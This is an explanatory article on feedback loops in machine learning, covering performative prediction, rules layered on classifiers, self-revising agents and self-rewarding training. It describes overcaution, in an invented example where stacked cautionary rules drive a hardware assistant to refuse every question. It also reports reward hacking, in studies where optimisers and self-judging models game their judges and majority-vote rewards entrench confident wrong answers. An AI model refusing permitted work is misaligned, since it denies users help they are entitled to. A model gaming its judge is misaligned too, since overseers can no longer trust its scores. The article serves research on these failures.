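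Perdomo and colleagues' example of estimating a mean is the linear model again. Suppose the assistant tells customers how many coats of varnish people apply on average, and the true average becomes $1 + \varepsilon\theta$ after the assistant publishes the estimate $\theta$. With squared loss, the best estimate is the mean of the data, so retraining gives $\theta' = 1 + \varepsilon\theta$. Here $\beta = \gamma$, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the estimate goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approaches 2. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the estimate rises by one coat every time and no stable point exists.

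Perdomo and colleagues also showed that convergence can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. For instance, if the loss is linear in $\theta$, its minimum is at one end of the allowed range. In their example with such a loss, the model jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data depend on it, although 0 is a stable point.

In a simulation based on a public credit dataset, loan applicants could adjust two features in response to the model. Retraining settled when their response was weak and oscillated when it was strong. The records were real, but the researchers had to invent the applicants' reactions, so the result illustrates the theorem but does not show how large $\varepsilon$ is at any actual bank.

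*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is even slightly above the threshold of 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. No fast algorithm is known for that problem, so the difficulty is not specific to one retraining method. The result holds even with a quadratic loss and linear shifts in the data.

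### A stable model may not be the best one

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces. Another model might produce different data and do better on them.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable value and the value with the lowest loss, using a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one case, heads has a probability of $0.7 + 0.2\theta$, and the model predicts $0.5 + \theta$. (A second, mirror-image case keeps the model from learning a constant.) The stable value of $\theta$ is 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and heads comes up 75% of the time. The loss is lowest when $\theta$ is one third. The model then predicts 83% and heads comes up only 77% of the time, but the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

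The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which fits the model to present data, from *steering*, which pushes the data towards something easier to predict. The model with the lowest loss may achieve it by steering. An assistant that updates its own values could lower its chosen loss by making customers' questions more uniform, which few people would call an improvement.

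Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model. If the loss is strongly convex and does not change too steeply with the data, every stable point lies within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$ of the point with the lowest loss, so weak feedback does limited damage. Without such conditions, a stable point can have the highest loss of any point.

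Confirming that a model is stable is also much easier than confirming that it is the best. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that anyone can check stability by retraining a model on the data it produces and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that it is the best, one would have to know how well each other model would do on the data it would itself produce.

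### Abrupt responses and mixtures of models

If the data change abruptly in response to the model, there may be no stable point. Suppose the shops' software forecasts the probability that a varnish will sell out. At 50% or more, the manager orders extra stock and the varnish never sells out. Below 50%, the manager orders nothing and it always sells out, so no forecast is correct once the manager has acted on it. A forecast of 100% leads to plenty of stock, and retraining on the latest data then produces a forecast of 0%. The varnish sells out, retraining produces 100%, and the cycle repeats.

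This cannot happen if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast and both lie between 0 and 1, because some forecast must then come true. Plotted against the forecast, the outcome is an unbroken curve across a square, so it has to meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount this argument, made in the 1950s by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and by Herbert Simon. Retraining may still fail to find that forecast, as it did with the gain of −1.2.

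Thresholds are common in practice. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) mention schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff can receive extra help, and graduation rates jump at that cutoff. Farina and Perdomo prove that a kind of stability is possible even with such jumps if the system chooses at random among several models.

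Farina and Perdomo's result concerns *no-regret* algorithms. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever data arrive. Suppose each new decision uses a model picked at random from those such an algorithm used over $T$ rounds. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable up to an error of the regret divided by $T$, meaning that no single model would do better by more than that on the data the mixture produces. The proof assumes bounded losses but nothing about how people respond. The algorithm's low regret is measured on the data it actually saw, but it carries over to the mixture because the algorithm chose each model before seeing that model's data, so the sampling error averages out.

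In the varnish example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest makes the forecasts settle. Starting from 100%, they become 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and so on, approaching 50%. Each forecast is still wrong, but over many rounds no fixed forecast would have done better.

Farina and Perdomo's theorem also covers several models that affect one another's data, without the condition that an earlier result required. That result squared each model's $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, added the squares, and required the square root of the total to be below 1. Two models at 0.8 each would meet this condition alone but not together, because their combined value is about 1.13.

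They suggest that their result explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback, but this is true only in a limited sense. If the refusal loop runs away until the assistant refuses every question, a model that predicts universal refusal is stable, because its data contain only refusals. Low regret rules out an obvious improvement on the data the system has seen, but it doesn't stop those data from becoming absurd. When people respond to the whole history of models, the theorem doesn't even require the data to settle.

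### Neural networks and edited text

The convergence theorem does not directly cover neural networks, because their loss is not strongly convex in the parameters. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions. The network therefore typically has several equally good minima, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by measuring changes in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, even for a neural network. But they need a stricter limit on how the data respond to the model, and any kind of case that is possible under one model must be possible under every other. They give an example that meets their other conditions, and a weaker limit based on earth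 mover's distance, but alternates between two models forever. In a simulated lending task, a network with six hidden units settled where their theory predicted.

Their theorem assumes that each retraining finds the best or nearly the best network, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPRINT-SVRG*, drop this assumption and prove convergence only to the neighbourhood of a point where the loss is flat on the model's own data. That point need not be a minimum, and the neighbourhood is larger when the data is more sensitive to changes in the model.

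Written rules fit the theory even less well. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two rules, because a small edit can have a large effect, much like crossing a threshold. Deleting "not", for example, changes one word and reverses the meaning. A language model that proposes edits is also not minimising a known loss, and its proposals may differ between runs.

All of these theorems keep the loss fixed while the data change, which creates a further mismatch for systems that update their own values. In the hardware assistant, the update also changes the classifier, which is part of the judge. One could treat the rules, classifier and memory as a single state and ask whether the nightly update is a contraction, but strong convexity and smoothness would no longer give the value of $q$. Showing that such an update contracts, including in self-rewarding training, requires specifying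 a distance and proving that one factor below 1 works for every pair of states. A few rounds of shrinking changes would not be enough, as $x + 1/x$ shows.

The theorems still show what to measure in systems that don't meet their assumptions. The bound $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ combines how strongly the data respond to the system with how strongly the update responds to the data, and reducing either one lowers it. In the hardware assistant, the first is the number of new refusals that a slightly stricter classifier causes, and the second is how much stricter the classifier becomes when those refusals enter its training set. Engineers could estimate both by experiment without assuming convexity, though the estimates would hold only near the state they tested.

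## Loops between added rules and learned components

Engineers often add a written rule because a learned component made a mistake. The rule may fix that mistake and also change the examples the component trains on next. A loop can form when the rule determines which cases the component sees, when the rule acts on a learned score, or when each correction causes a new error that requires another rule.

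### Rules that decide which cases a classifier sees

Suppose the hardware shops employ one person to read the assistant's conversations and mark dangerous answers, which become training data for the classifier. Each day, a rule assigns this reviewer conversations about either paint or solvents. The more dangerous answers earlier reviews found in a topic, the more likely the rule is to choose it. A topic the reviewer skips produces no new records, however many dangerous answers it contains.

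Predictive policing has the same structure. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who visits one of two areas each day, with odds set by past crime records, and adds a record if a crime turns up. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and 11% in the other, the share of visits to the second area approaches 100%. If the chances are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the initial records, so the records never provide evidence that the areas are alike.

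Crimes that residents report weaken this loop, because they enter the records wherever the officer is. Let $w$ be the weight of residents' reports in the records, and let $x$ be the first area's share of visits. The share settles when new records arrive in the same proportion as the old ones:

$$x = \frac{0.10(1-w)x + 0.10w}{(1-w)\,[0.10x + 0.11(1-x)] + 0.21w}$$

Without reports from residents, the first area ends up with no visits. Its share rises to about 9% when reports have a weight of 1%, 38% at 10%, and 46% at 50%. A fair share would be just under 48%, so even a modest independent source of records removes most of the distortion. But this assumes that residents of both areas report crimes at the true rate. Customer complaints could do the same for the hardware shops only if people who got bad advice about solvents were as likely to notice and complain as those who got bad advice about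 paint.

### Rules that act on a learned score

Suppose an assistant refuses any question that a classifier gives a harm score above 0.5. Retraining the classifier can change the rule's effect without changing its text. For example, 50 of 1,000 questions might score above 0.5 and another 30 between 0.45 and 0.5. If retraining raises every score by 0.05, refusals go from 50 to 80, but an engineer comparing the written rules before and after would find no difference. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, drawing on their experience with large machine learning systems, warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that a threshold set by hand may no longer be valid once the model behind it updates.

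A threshold also turns an uncertain score into a yes or no, which can distort the next round of training. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photos of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, who look the same in the pictures. The most accurate classifier labels them all as nurses. If those labels enter the next training set, the proportion of nurses in the data rises. A classifier that labeled a random two thirds as nurses would make more mistakes but keep the proportion the same.

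The hardware assistant has the same problem if 60% of the questions about drain cleaner are dangerous and the classifier can't tell which. The classifier correctly gives them all a score of 0.6, the assistant refuses them all, and they are then all labeled dangerous in the training data. Answering a random 40% of them would be unsafe, but the update step could store 0.6 as the training label instead of 1.

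Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Suppose each newly trained model reproduces the bias in its training data to within $\delta$. If people keep adding their own labels, the total bias never exceeds $\delta$ multiplied by the ratio of all new labels to human ones. The limit is $2\delta$ if people provide half of the new labels and $10\delta$ if they provide a tenth. The theorem gives no limit without human labels. It assumes that the model affects only the labels, not the mix of questions or photos.

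### Two cautious rules that run away together

An invented example shows how two rules, each stable alone, can produce runaway refusals. The first is the shops' existing rule that the nightly retraining counts every refused question as harmful. Let $r$ be the share of questions that the assistant refuses today and $r'$ the share it refuses tomorrow. Some 5% of questions break a written rule whatever happened the day before. In addition, every 100 refusals today lead the retrained classifier to flag 50 more questions tomorrow. This gives

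$$r' = 0.05 + kr,$$

where $k$, the gain, is 0.5, so the share settles at 10%.

Then a customer gets around a refusal by rewording the question, so an engineer adds a second cautionary rule, which tells the assistant to refuse anything that closely resembles a question it refused the day before. Suppose that for every 100 refusals today, this rule catches 60 questions tomorrow that the classifier would have let through. The gain rises from 0.5 to 1.1. The share of questions refused rises from 10% to 16%, 22.6% and 29.9% over the next three days, and by the tenth day the assistant refuses every question.

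Each rule looked reasonable alone. With only the retraining rule, refusals had already settled at 10%. If the engineer had tested the resemblance rule without retraining, the gain would have been 0.6 and refusals would have settled at 12.5%. Only a test with both rules running for several days would have shown the problem.

The formula makes the loop look easier to undo than it would be, because it includes only the latest day's refusals. If the engineer removed the resemblance rule on the third day, the share would drop from 29.9% to 20%, then to 15%, and return to 10%. A classifier that trained on every refusal it had ever recorded would keep learning from the false labels after the rule was gone.

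The closest parallel with real records is *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), a study of models that predict which intensive care patients will die. If a doctor trusts a wrong prediction of death and switches the patient to palliative care, the patient may die as a result, and the record then appears to confirm the prediction. Adam and colleagues used 31,269 records from a Boston hospital and simulated the doctors. When the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, the simulation relabeled that patient as a death in the data for the model's next update.

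In one test, the model at first wrongly predicted death for 20% of the survivors, and this share kept rising over about 50 updates. The researchers reset the threshold after each update to bring the share back to 20%, but it still rose because the data they used to choose the new threshold already recorded some survivors as dead. The rise was worse when they left the threshold alone.

This decline was hard to see in AUC, a common measure of a model's quality. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ranking hardly changed while more and more survivors' scores crossed the threshold. In another test, which followed the records year by year, a model trained once did better than one retrained on the affected data. Without the feedback, retraining was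 better. The errors also grew more slowly when the simulated doctors trusted the model less, but the study doesn't show how often real doctors would follow such a prediction.

### Corrections that cause the next error

The update step can also produce a chain of rules, each repairing damage caused by the previous one. For example, customers might complain about refusals of harmless questions about varnish, so the update step adds a rule to answer every question about varnish. Those questions disappear from the refusals and therefore from the classifier's harmful examples. Some of them involved drying varnish with a blowtorch, so the classifier now gives lower scores to blowtorch questions in general.

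Next, the assistant tells someone how to strip old paint with a blowtorch and forgets to mention lead fumes. The update step adds a rule to refuse all questions about blowtorches. Plumbers who ask about soldering pipes now get refusals, the retraining counts their questions as harmful, and scores rise for other plumbing questions. More complaints lead to a proposal for another exception, even though every rule in this chain fixed the error that prompted it.

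Sculley and colleagues describe a related problem they call a *correction cascade*. It starts when engineers train a small correction on top of a model that solves almost the right problem, because this is quicker than building a new model. Later they add a correction to the correction. The cascade can reach an "improvement deadlock", where improving any single component makes the whole system worse.

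A written rule can cause the same deadlock. If the classifier scores varnish questions 0.2 too high, an engineer might add a rule that subtracts 0.2 from them. A later version of the classifier scores them correctly, but the rule still subtracts 0.2, so a dangerous question that should score 0.6 scores 0.4 and the assistant answers it. A judge that tests changes one at a time will reject the better classifier. It will also reject removing the rule while the old classifier is in use, because scores would again be too high. The system improves only if both changes happen together, so even careful testing of single changes would leave the faulty classifier and the rule in place.

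Some loops pass through systems that seem unconnected. Sculley and colleagues call these *hidden feedback loops* and give the example of a web page where one program chooses the products and another chooses the reviews. Improving one program changes what people click, which changes the other's data. At the hardware shops, sales of a varnish would fall if the assistant stopped recommending it. The stock-ordering software would then order less, and when the varnish ran out, the assistant's rule against recommending out-of-stock products would keep it out of the answers. An engineer who inspected only the assistant would see a sensible rule working as intended and could miss that the assistant had helped cause the shortage.

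### A clinical study of self-revised instructions

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest experiment on corrections that undo one another. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital tested Pythia, an open-source system that rewrites its own instructions for finding symptoms in doctors' notes. The underlying language model, Llama 3.1 70B, stayed the same, so only the instructions changed.

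Pythia starts with just the name of a symptom, such as "brain fog". One agent reads each note and answers yes or no. If it misses too many cases, another agent explains each miss, and a third rewrites the instructions to catch similar cases. If there are too many false alarms, a matching pair of agents adds exclusions. If a rewrite lowers the overall score, Pythia goes back to the previous version and uses the failed one as an example of what to avoid.

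Cagan and colleagues had 400 notes that clinicians had labeled. Pythia used 200 to develop its instructions, and the researchers kept the other 200 for validation. They ran seven rounds for each of three symptoms and measured the results by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the system finds most real cases and raises few false alarms. The table gives the F1 scores on the validation notes, including those for a simple search for terms from the medical literature.

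| Symptom | Share of notes | First round | Seventh round | With guiding agent | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Scores for all three symptoms were lower after seven rounds than after the first. For brain fog, the share of real cases that Pythia found swung between 0% and 100%, and it found none in rounds three and six. According to Cagan and colleagues, instructions that reduced false alarms also made Pythia miss real cases, attempts to recover those cases overshot, and the swings grew. This resembles a correcting loop that reacts too strongly to each error.

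Pythia was 95% to 97% accurate even in the rounds when it found none of the real cases, because only 3% of the 200 notes, about six, were cases of brain fog. A system that always answered "no" would be 97% accurate. An accuracy of 95% means ten wrong answers, in this case about six missed patients and four false alarms.

The small number of cases also makes the cause of the swings uncertain. Each note changes the share of cases found by about 17 percentage points, so a small change in wording could have a large effect even without a steady tendency to overcorrect. Cagan and colleagues report that instability was worse for rarer symptoms, but the F1 score fell by 45% for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, and by 17% for chest pain.

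One of the two remedies the researchers tried was a *guiding agent*, which monitored the results and instructed Pythia to change direction whenever a round brought no improvement. On the development notes this reduced the swings and raised the F1 score for brain fog to 0.47, but on the validation notes the score was 0, because the new instructions fitted details of the development notes that did not recur. (CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary from the same research group, attributes stronger swings to the guiding agent, which does not match the paper.) The harm was mostly limited to brain fog; for shortness of breath, the guided system scored as well as the first round.

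The other remedy, a *selector agent*, let all seven rounds finish and then chose the version that scored best on the development notes. For all three symptoms it chose the version from the first round, so it prevented the collapse by discarding the six later rounds. For brain fog this gave an F1 of 0.25, more than four times the word list's, which had flagged every note. The second round would have scored 0.44, but the few cases in the development notes did not show this.

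Cagan and colleagues conclude that choosing among finished versions is safer than steering the process. Their study supports this for one guiding agent and one set of notes, and a guide with better information might do better. *Improving the Improver* (2026) describes a more elaborate guide for a medical agent, based on control engineering. This guide takes into account the current error, evidence from earlier trials and the likely risks of each proposed change. A separate judge then decides whether to adopt the change.

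### Creature words in OpenAI's models

Rewarding one writing style can affect later models, as a harmless habit in ChatGPT shows. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and the increase became easy to notice with GPT-5.4.

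OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Its system prompt asked for playful language, and during training a reward signal favored answers in that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal gave answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher scores than other answers to the same problems. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

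During training, creature words also became more common in answers without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with the prompt. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes the words more frequent, some of the model's answers become examples for later training, and the next model uses the words even more readily. It found many examples containing these words in the training data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did after the personality was removed.

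This is good evidence that the reward's effect spread beyond the setting OpenAI intended. It is weaker evidence that reused answers amplified the effect, because OpenAI does not report how much they contributed. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those answers. The loop also ran through people and several model releases, since OpenAI's staff chose the training data and no model updated itself.

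OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added a written rule for Codex, its coding tool. The rule, which software developer Willison (2026) copied to his blog, forbids talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

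The rule corrects the model's answers but leaves the learned habit in place, and OpenAI published a command that removes the rule for users who want the creatures back. Training a later model on answers written under the rule might help weaken the habit, because those answers rarely mention goblins. Meanwhile, counting goblins in Codex no longer shows how strong the habit is, because the count also depends on how well the model follows the rule.

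## Judges that train on what they approved

In *self-judged training*, a model chooses which answers go into later training, a choice that OpenAI's staff made in the goblin case. The model being trained writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and a program keeps the highest-scoring ones for the model to train on. The next round starts with the newly trained model.

Suppose the hardware shops trained their language model this way. It writes six answers to a question about removing rust, and the two with the highest scores happen to be chatty. After training, its next six answers are a little chattier. If chatty answers keep getting high scores, the model will keep getting chattier, although nobody wanted it to.

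### Frozen judges and changing judges

A *frozen judge* applies the same standard in every round. The model's answers still feed back into its training, so the model tends towards whatever the judge scores highest, which may reflect a flaw in the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording the judge rewarded, without the precision that wording was supposed to indicate.

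A frozen judge can also become less reliable as the answers change. It may agree with people about ordinary answers but not about the unusual ones that later rounds produce. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for this loss of agreement.

In self-rewarding training, the same model writes and scores the answers, so the judge's errors also carry over into the next judge, which adds a second feedback loop. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method for training chemistry models, keeps its judge frozen because a changing reward can destabilise training and makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement.

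The evidence on judges that change during training is mixed. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a model that learned to write code and estimate its own reward at the same time. Its pass rate on the training problems peaked at about 70% while its score on a separate coding test was falling. But in *J-Zero* (2026), a judge that adapted along with the model improved slightly on an independent test, from 92.61% to 93.95%. That test used a standard set of answer pairs, so it does not measure how well the judge assessed the model's own latest answers.

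### When author and judge share a conversation

A judge's standard can shift even if nobody trains it. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored and commented on each of 23 human-written essays, the author rewrote it, and the process repeated five times. Human graders scored the same drafts using the same instructions.

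The judge's scores rose well above those of the human graders, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The model could therefore grade the essays reasonably well, but something about the repeated exchange inflated its scores.

Pan and colleagues suspected that the gap between the judge's scores and human scores came from the conversation the author and judge shared. When both saw the same number of earlier drafts, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones. When one saw more drafts than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that a shared context leads both roles to misread the grading instructions in the same way. Human and model scores kept rising together on grammar and punctuation, but the human scores levelled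 off or fell on depth, detail and style.

GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and both models are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The experiment still shows that a judge's standard can shift even when its weights are fixed, if the text it reads keeps changing.

### How far one round moves a value

Biologists have long used a simple formula to predict how selection changes a population, for example when a breeder keeps only the woolliest sheep. The same formula can predict how a judge's choices change a model:

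$$\text{expected shift} = \text{spread} \times \text{agreement}$$

The *spread* is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores on some value, such as how cautious each answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. The *agreement* is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences, from −1 to 1. If the candidates average 0.50 for caution, with a spread of 0.30 and an agreement of 0.40, the answers that the judge keeps should average

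$$0.50 + 0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.62.$$

If training reproduces those answers faithfully, the next model will also score about 0.62. If the spread is zero, every candidate is equally cautious, so choosing among them cannot change the average.

A judge can make the model more cautious without scoring caution. If it gives long answers higher scores, and cautious answers tend to be longer, the agreement between its scores and caution is positive, and the model becomes more cautious.

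The formula has no term for how selective the judge is. This matters little when the judge keeps two candidates out of six. If scores follow a bell curve, the best two average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the missing factor is close to 1. Keeping only the best candidate would make the shift about a third larger.

A five-week project in 2026 tested this model on two small language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first fine-tuned them to prefer risky gambles or to produce insecure code. In each round, the language model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept two, and the language model trained on those. The researcher then measured the fine-tuned tendency on separate prompts.

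Over 340 rounds, the average value of the kept answers predicted the next measurement with an average error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. Over whole runs, measurements from the first round alone predicted the final value with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change.

Most of the movement came in the first few rounds. In the simple case where each answer either takes a gamble or doesn't, the spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of answers that gamble. The spread is 0.50 when half of them do, 0.30 at 90%, and zero at 100%. A judge that favours gambling therefore moves the model quickly at first, then more slowly as the answers become more alike.

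At 100% the model is stuck, because even a judge that now preferred caution would have no cautious answer to keep. In one run where the value was stuck, the researcher added answers from the original model to the candidates, and the value began to move again. In another run, which had almost reached 100%, switching to a judge that always chose the least risky answer reversed the rise. The researcher tried each of these only once.

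The agreement also changed during a run, because it depends on which candidates the judge compares. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the value rose in some and fell in others. A forecast that treats the first round's agreement as fixed can't predict this split, and an engineer who ran the loop once could not tell whether the value would rise or fall the next time. Simulations with random errors better captured the range of outcomes, since 89% of the final values fell inside bands meant to hold 80%.

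The project used short training runs and tested only two traits. It measured insecure coding by asking the models about their coding habits, so it does not show whether the code they wrote became less secure. It also trained the models to imitate the kept answers, whereas most research on self-rewarding uses reinforcement learning, which can adjust the model based on every answer's reward.

### Why confident mistakes earn the most

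A common form of self-rewarding doesn't use a separate judge. The model writes perhaps 16 solutions to a maths problem, and a program treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards every solution that reaches it.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated how this changes a model's answers to a single problem. If each round of training went as far as the reward allowed, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2, an answer that the model gives 60% of the time rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real updates move the odds in the same direction, but less far. He, Zuo and colleagues call this *sharpening*, and the calculation is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

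They also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. For 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. Training could still help on other problems. In a further test, they trained the model on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and it went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on.

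With larger training sets, training by majority vote at first worked as well as training with a real answer key. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar collapse when a model's confidence was the reward for coding. A penalty for moving away from the starting model slowed the collapse but did not fully prevent it.

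Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, examined which errors in the reward cause the damage. Suppose a model solves a problem 16 times. Ten solutions give 12, which is wrong, four give 15, which is right, and two give 20. Majority voting rewards the ten wrong solutions and gives nothing to the four right ones. Tan and colleagues use three measures:

- *Reward noise* is the average difference between the actual reward and the reward from a correct answer key. Here 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong, so it is 0.875.
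- *Self-feedback bias* measures how closely the rewards match those the model would give on the basis of its own answers alone. Here it is 1, the maximum, because there is no other source of rewards.
- *Symmetry bias* shows whether the errors mostly reward wrong answers or withhold rewards from right ones. It is the ratio of missing reward to excess reward, minus the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A negative value indicates too much reward for wrong answers.

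The last measure can also be negative. Suppose the model also solves an easy problem correctly all 16 times. Across both problems, 20 solutions are right and 12 are wrong, a ratio of 1.67. If errors were equally common among right and wrong solutions, missing and excess rewards would have that ratio too. But four right solutions went unrewarded and ten wrong ones were rewarded, a ratio of 0.4. The symmetry bias is therefore 0.4 − 1.67, or about −1.27.

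More confidence makes the reward from majority voting worse only when the majority is wrong. Training on the problem above makes 12 more common, and so more likely to win the next vote. Once all 16 solutions give 12, they all earn the full reward. Many training methods learn only from differences in reward within such a group, so they then get no signal to change the answer.

Giving each solution a reward equal to its answer's share of the votes reduces the problem, though the most popular wrong answer still gets the highest reward. The wrong solutions that give 12 get 0.625 each instead of 1, the right ones get 0.25 instead of 0, and the noise falls from 0.875 to about 0.59.

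To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic, starting with correct rewards and adding different kinds of errors to them. For the same amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer rather than only weakening the push towards the right one. Making the reward depend more on the model's own answers helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

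### Why many problems can collapse together

Sharpening does not explain why a model can collapse into giving the same answer to unrelated problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a model trained by majority vote on science problems answered "0" to both a question about dissolving sugar and one about a spinning wheel, even though its working contained the correct answers. It received the full reward both times because all its solutions agreed.

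Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a loop that runs through many problems at once. With $N$ problems, a parameter that affects only one of them receives $1/N$ of the training signal, while every problem reinforces a shared tendency, such as a preference for 0. Adding problems therefore slows the sharpening of each one but not the growth of the shared tendency.

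The shared tendency grows only while the model is undecided. With votes among three solutions and two possible answers, that means while the favoured answer has a probability below about 79%. If the probability rises past that point quickly enough on the individual problems, a small shared tendency dies away. Otherwise, the tendency grows until every problem ends with the same answer.

In Ding's simulations, collapse began when

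$$\lambda^2 N G \approx 2.6.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less confident. If the model initially gives its favoured answers 62% of the time, $G$ is about 0.51. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, collapse would begin at about 56 problems, and halving $\lambda$ would raise that to about 225. An engineer who tested the loop on 20 problems would not see the collapse in either case.

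This fits He and colleagues' finding that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and went wrong with 512 or more. In a small neural network, Ding prevented the collapse entirely by removing the shared direction and caused it again by restoring that direction. The theory's predictions ranked individual runs by risk but underestimated how often they collapsed.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a related explanation for why majority voting often works as well as it does. The result depends on whether errors across a whole batch of problems share a component, because unrelated errors can largely cancel in the average update while a shared component adds up. Researchers have not settled when training without an answer key works, and most of these experiments used small models.

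### Several models as the judge

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to pool votes from more than one model. By default, they train two models, each of which writes eight solutions to a problem. If one model confidently answers 12 and the other 15, neither answer gets a large majority. The method then relies more on vote shares than on all-or-nothing rewards, and it trains on fewer of the solutions that gave the winning answer. After training, they merge the two models into one, so running the result takes no more compute than running a single model.

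The table gives their results on six sets of competition maths problems, with eight attempts at each problem.

| Training | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Language model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote of one model | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two models voting together | 37.5% | 52.8% |
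| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Tan and colleagues describe the ensemble as 6.2% better than the best earlier method and 3.6% worse than an answer key. These figures are relative. The absolute differences in accuracy are 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. Letting a language model judge the answers roughly halved the accuracy of the untrained model.

The last column shows a loss that does not appear in the averages. After every kind of self-rewarding, including the ensemble, the model solved fewer problems at least once than it had before training. Sharpening can produce this pattern. Suppose a model answers seven out of ten problems correctly 60% of the time. On the other three, its most common answer is wrong, and it is right 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 48%, and with eight attempts it should solve about 95% of such problems at least once. If training makes it always give its most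 common answer, both figures become 70%. The average has risen by 22 points, but the model can no longer solve three of the ten problems.

An ensemble can't correct a mistake that its members share. When the pooled majority was wrong, selecting solutions with the method reduced the reward noise from 65.5% to 50.5%, so about half of the reward was still wrong.

### Copying without choosing

If a model trains on all its answers instead of the highest-scoring ones, its traits usually don't grow. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism. They then trained each new model on text from the one before it. (An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect.)

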